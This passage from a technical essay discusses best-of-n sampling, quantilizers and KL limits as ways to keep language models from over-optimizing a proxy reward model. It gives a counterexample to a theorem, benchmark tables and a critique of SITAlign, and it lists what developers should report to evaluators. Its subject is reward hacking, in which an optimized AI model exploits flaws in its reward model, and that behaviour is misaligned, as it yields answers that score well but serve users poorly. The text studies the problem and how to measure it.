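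Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, the average true reward has at most one turning point, for any bounded true reward. This is too strong. Suppose responses are good in the bottom half of the proxy ranking, bad from there to the 99th percentile, good above that, and bad again in the top 1 in 100,000. Best-of-n then selects a good response with probability 0.51 at n = 1, 0.10 at n = 10, 0.99 at n = 500 and 0.37 at n = 100,000. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if the true reward has at most one turning point as the proxy score rises. Otherwise, an average true reward that is still rising at the largest n tested is weak evidence about what happens at larger n.

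Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider limits on the whole distribution too conservative because they hold back good unusual responses along with those that exploit the reward model. Their method lowers the scores of atypical responses. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and its error on a new response measures how atypical that response is. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the best n and at n = 512. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K problems.

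| Benchmark | Proxy reward only | Proxy reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

All three columns use best-of-n, so at n = 512 they have the same limit of 512 on the peak ratio and the same idealized KL divergence of 5.24 nats. Yet accuracy on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, is 1.7 percent in one column and 22.1 percent in another. Distance from the base model limits how much harm an agent can do, but it didn't predict the harm here. The difference came from the score used to rank the responses. In two of the three benchmarks, the best method ignored the proxy reward and chose the most typical response, so using the reward model hurt performance on those tasks.

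A method with "satisficing" in its name can still be a strong optimizer. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, which chooses each token to maximize one reward, such as helpfulness, minus a KL penalty, while other rewards, such as harmlessness, only have to reach a threshold. To support the use of thresholds, the paper reports that GPT-4 judged over 90 percent of responses harmless once their harmlessness score was at least −12 on a scale from −36 to 0. In GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness, SITAlign had a 22.3 percent advantage over an earlier method that maximizes a weighted mix of rewards. But SITAlign's main reward has no threshold, so it can still be over-optimized. The harmlessness threshold also applies to an average, the ambiguity that Armstrong found in satisficers, so a policy that scores −5 nine times in ten and −35 otherwise averages −8 and meets the threshold.

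### What a developer should report

A single divergence is not enough to support a claim that a deployed system optimizes mildly. An outside evaluator would need at least five things.

- *The base model.* The developer should name the exact version and describe any tuning it already had. If the base model has itself gone through reinforcement learning, a 0.1-quantilizer over it is only guaranteed to stay close to that tuned model. Its peak ratio relative to the original could be ten times whatever the tuning produced.
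- *The value of q or n, and the score that ranks the responses.* Yu and colleagues' results show how much the score matters at the same n. A model tuned by reinforcement learning has no q or n, so its developer should give the average proxy reward and the total KL divergence.
- *The peak ratio.* For a quantilizer or best-of-n, the limit follows from the sampling method, and an evaluator can check the code. For a tuned model, an evaluator with access to both models can write out a harmful response and compute its probability under each, without waiting for it to appear in millions of trials. This can expose a high ratio but cannot prove that none exists, because nobody can try every text.
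- *The number of steps.* An agent that uses best-of-19 for each of 20 turns has a total divergence of about 40 nats, and its peak ratio over the whole conversation can reach 19<sup>20</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The figure for one turn would look very mild.
- *The result of changing the conditions.* The developer should publish true reward, with human ratings where possible, for values of n well beyond the one in use and for tasks unlike those that the reward model learned from. The developer should also give the proxy reward with ten times as many draws, which a real quantilizer would leave unchanged.
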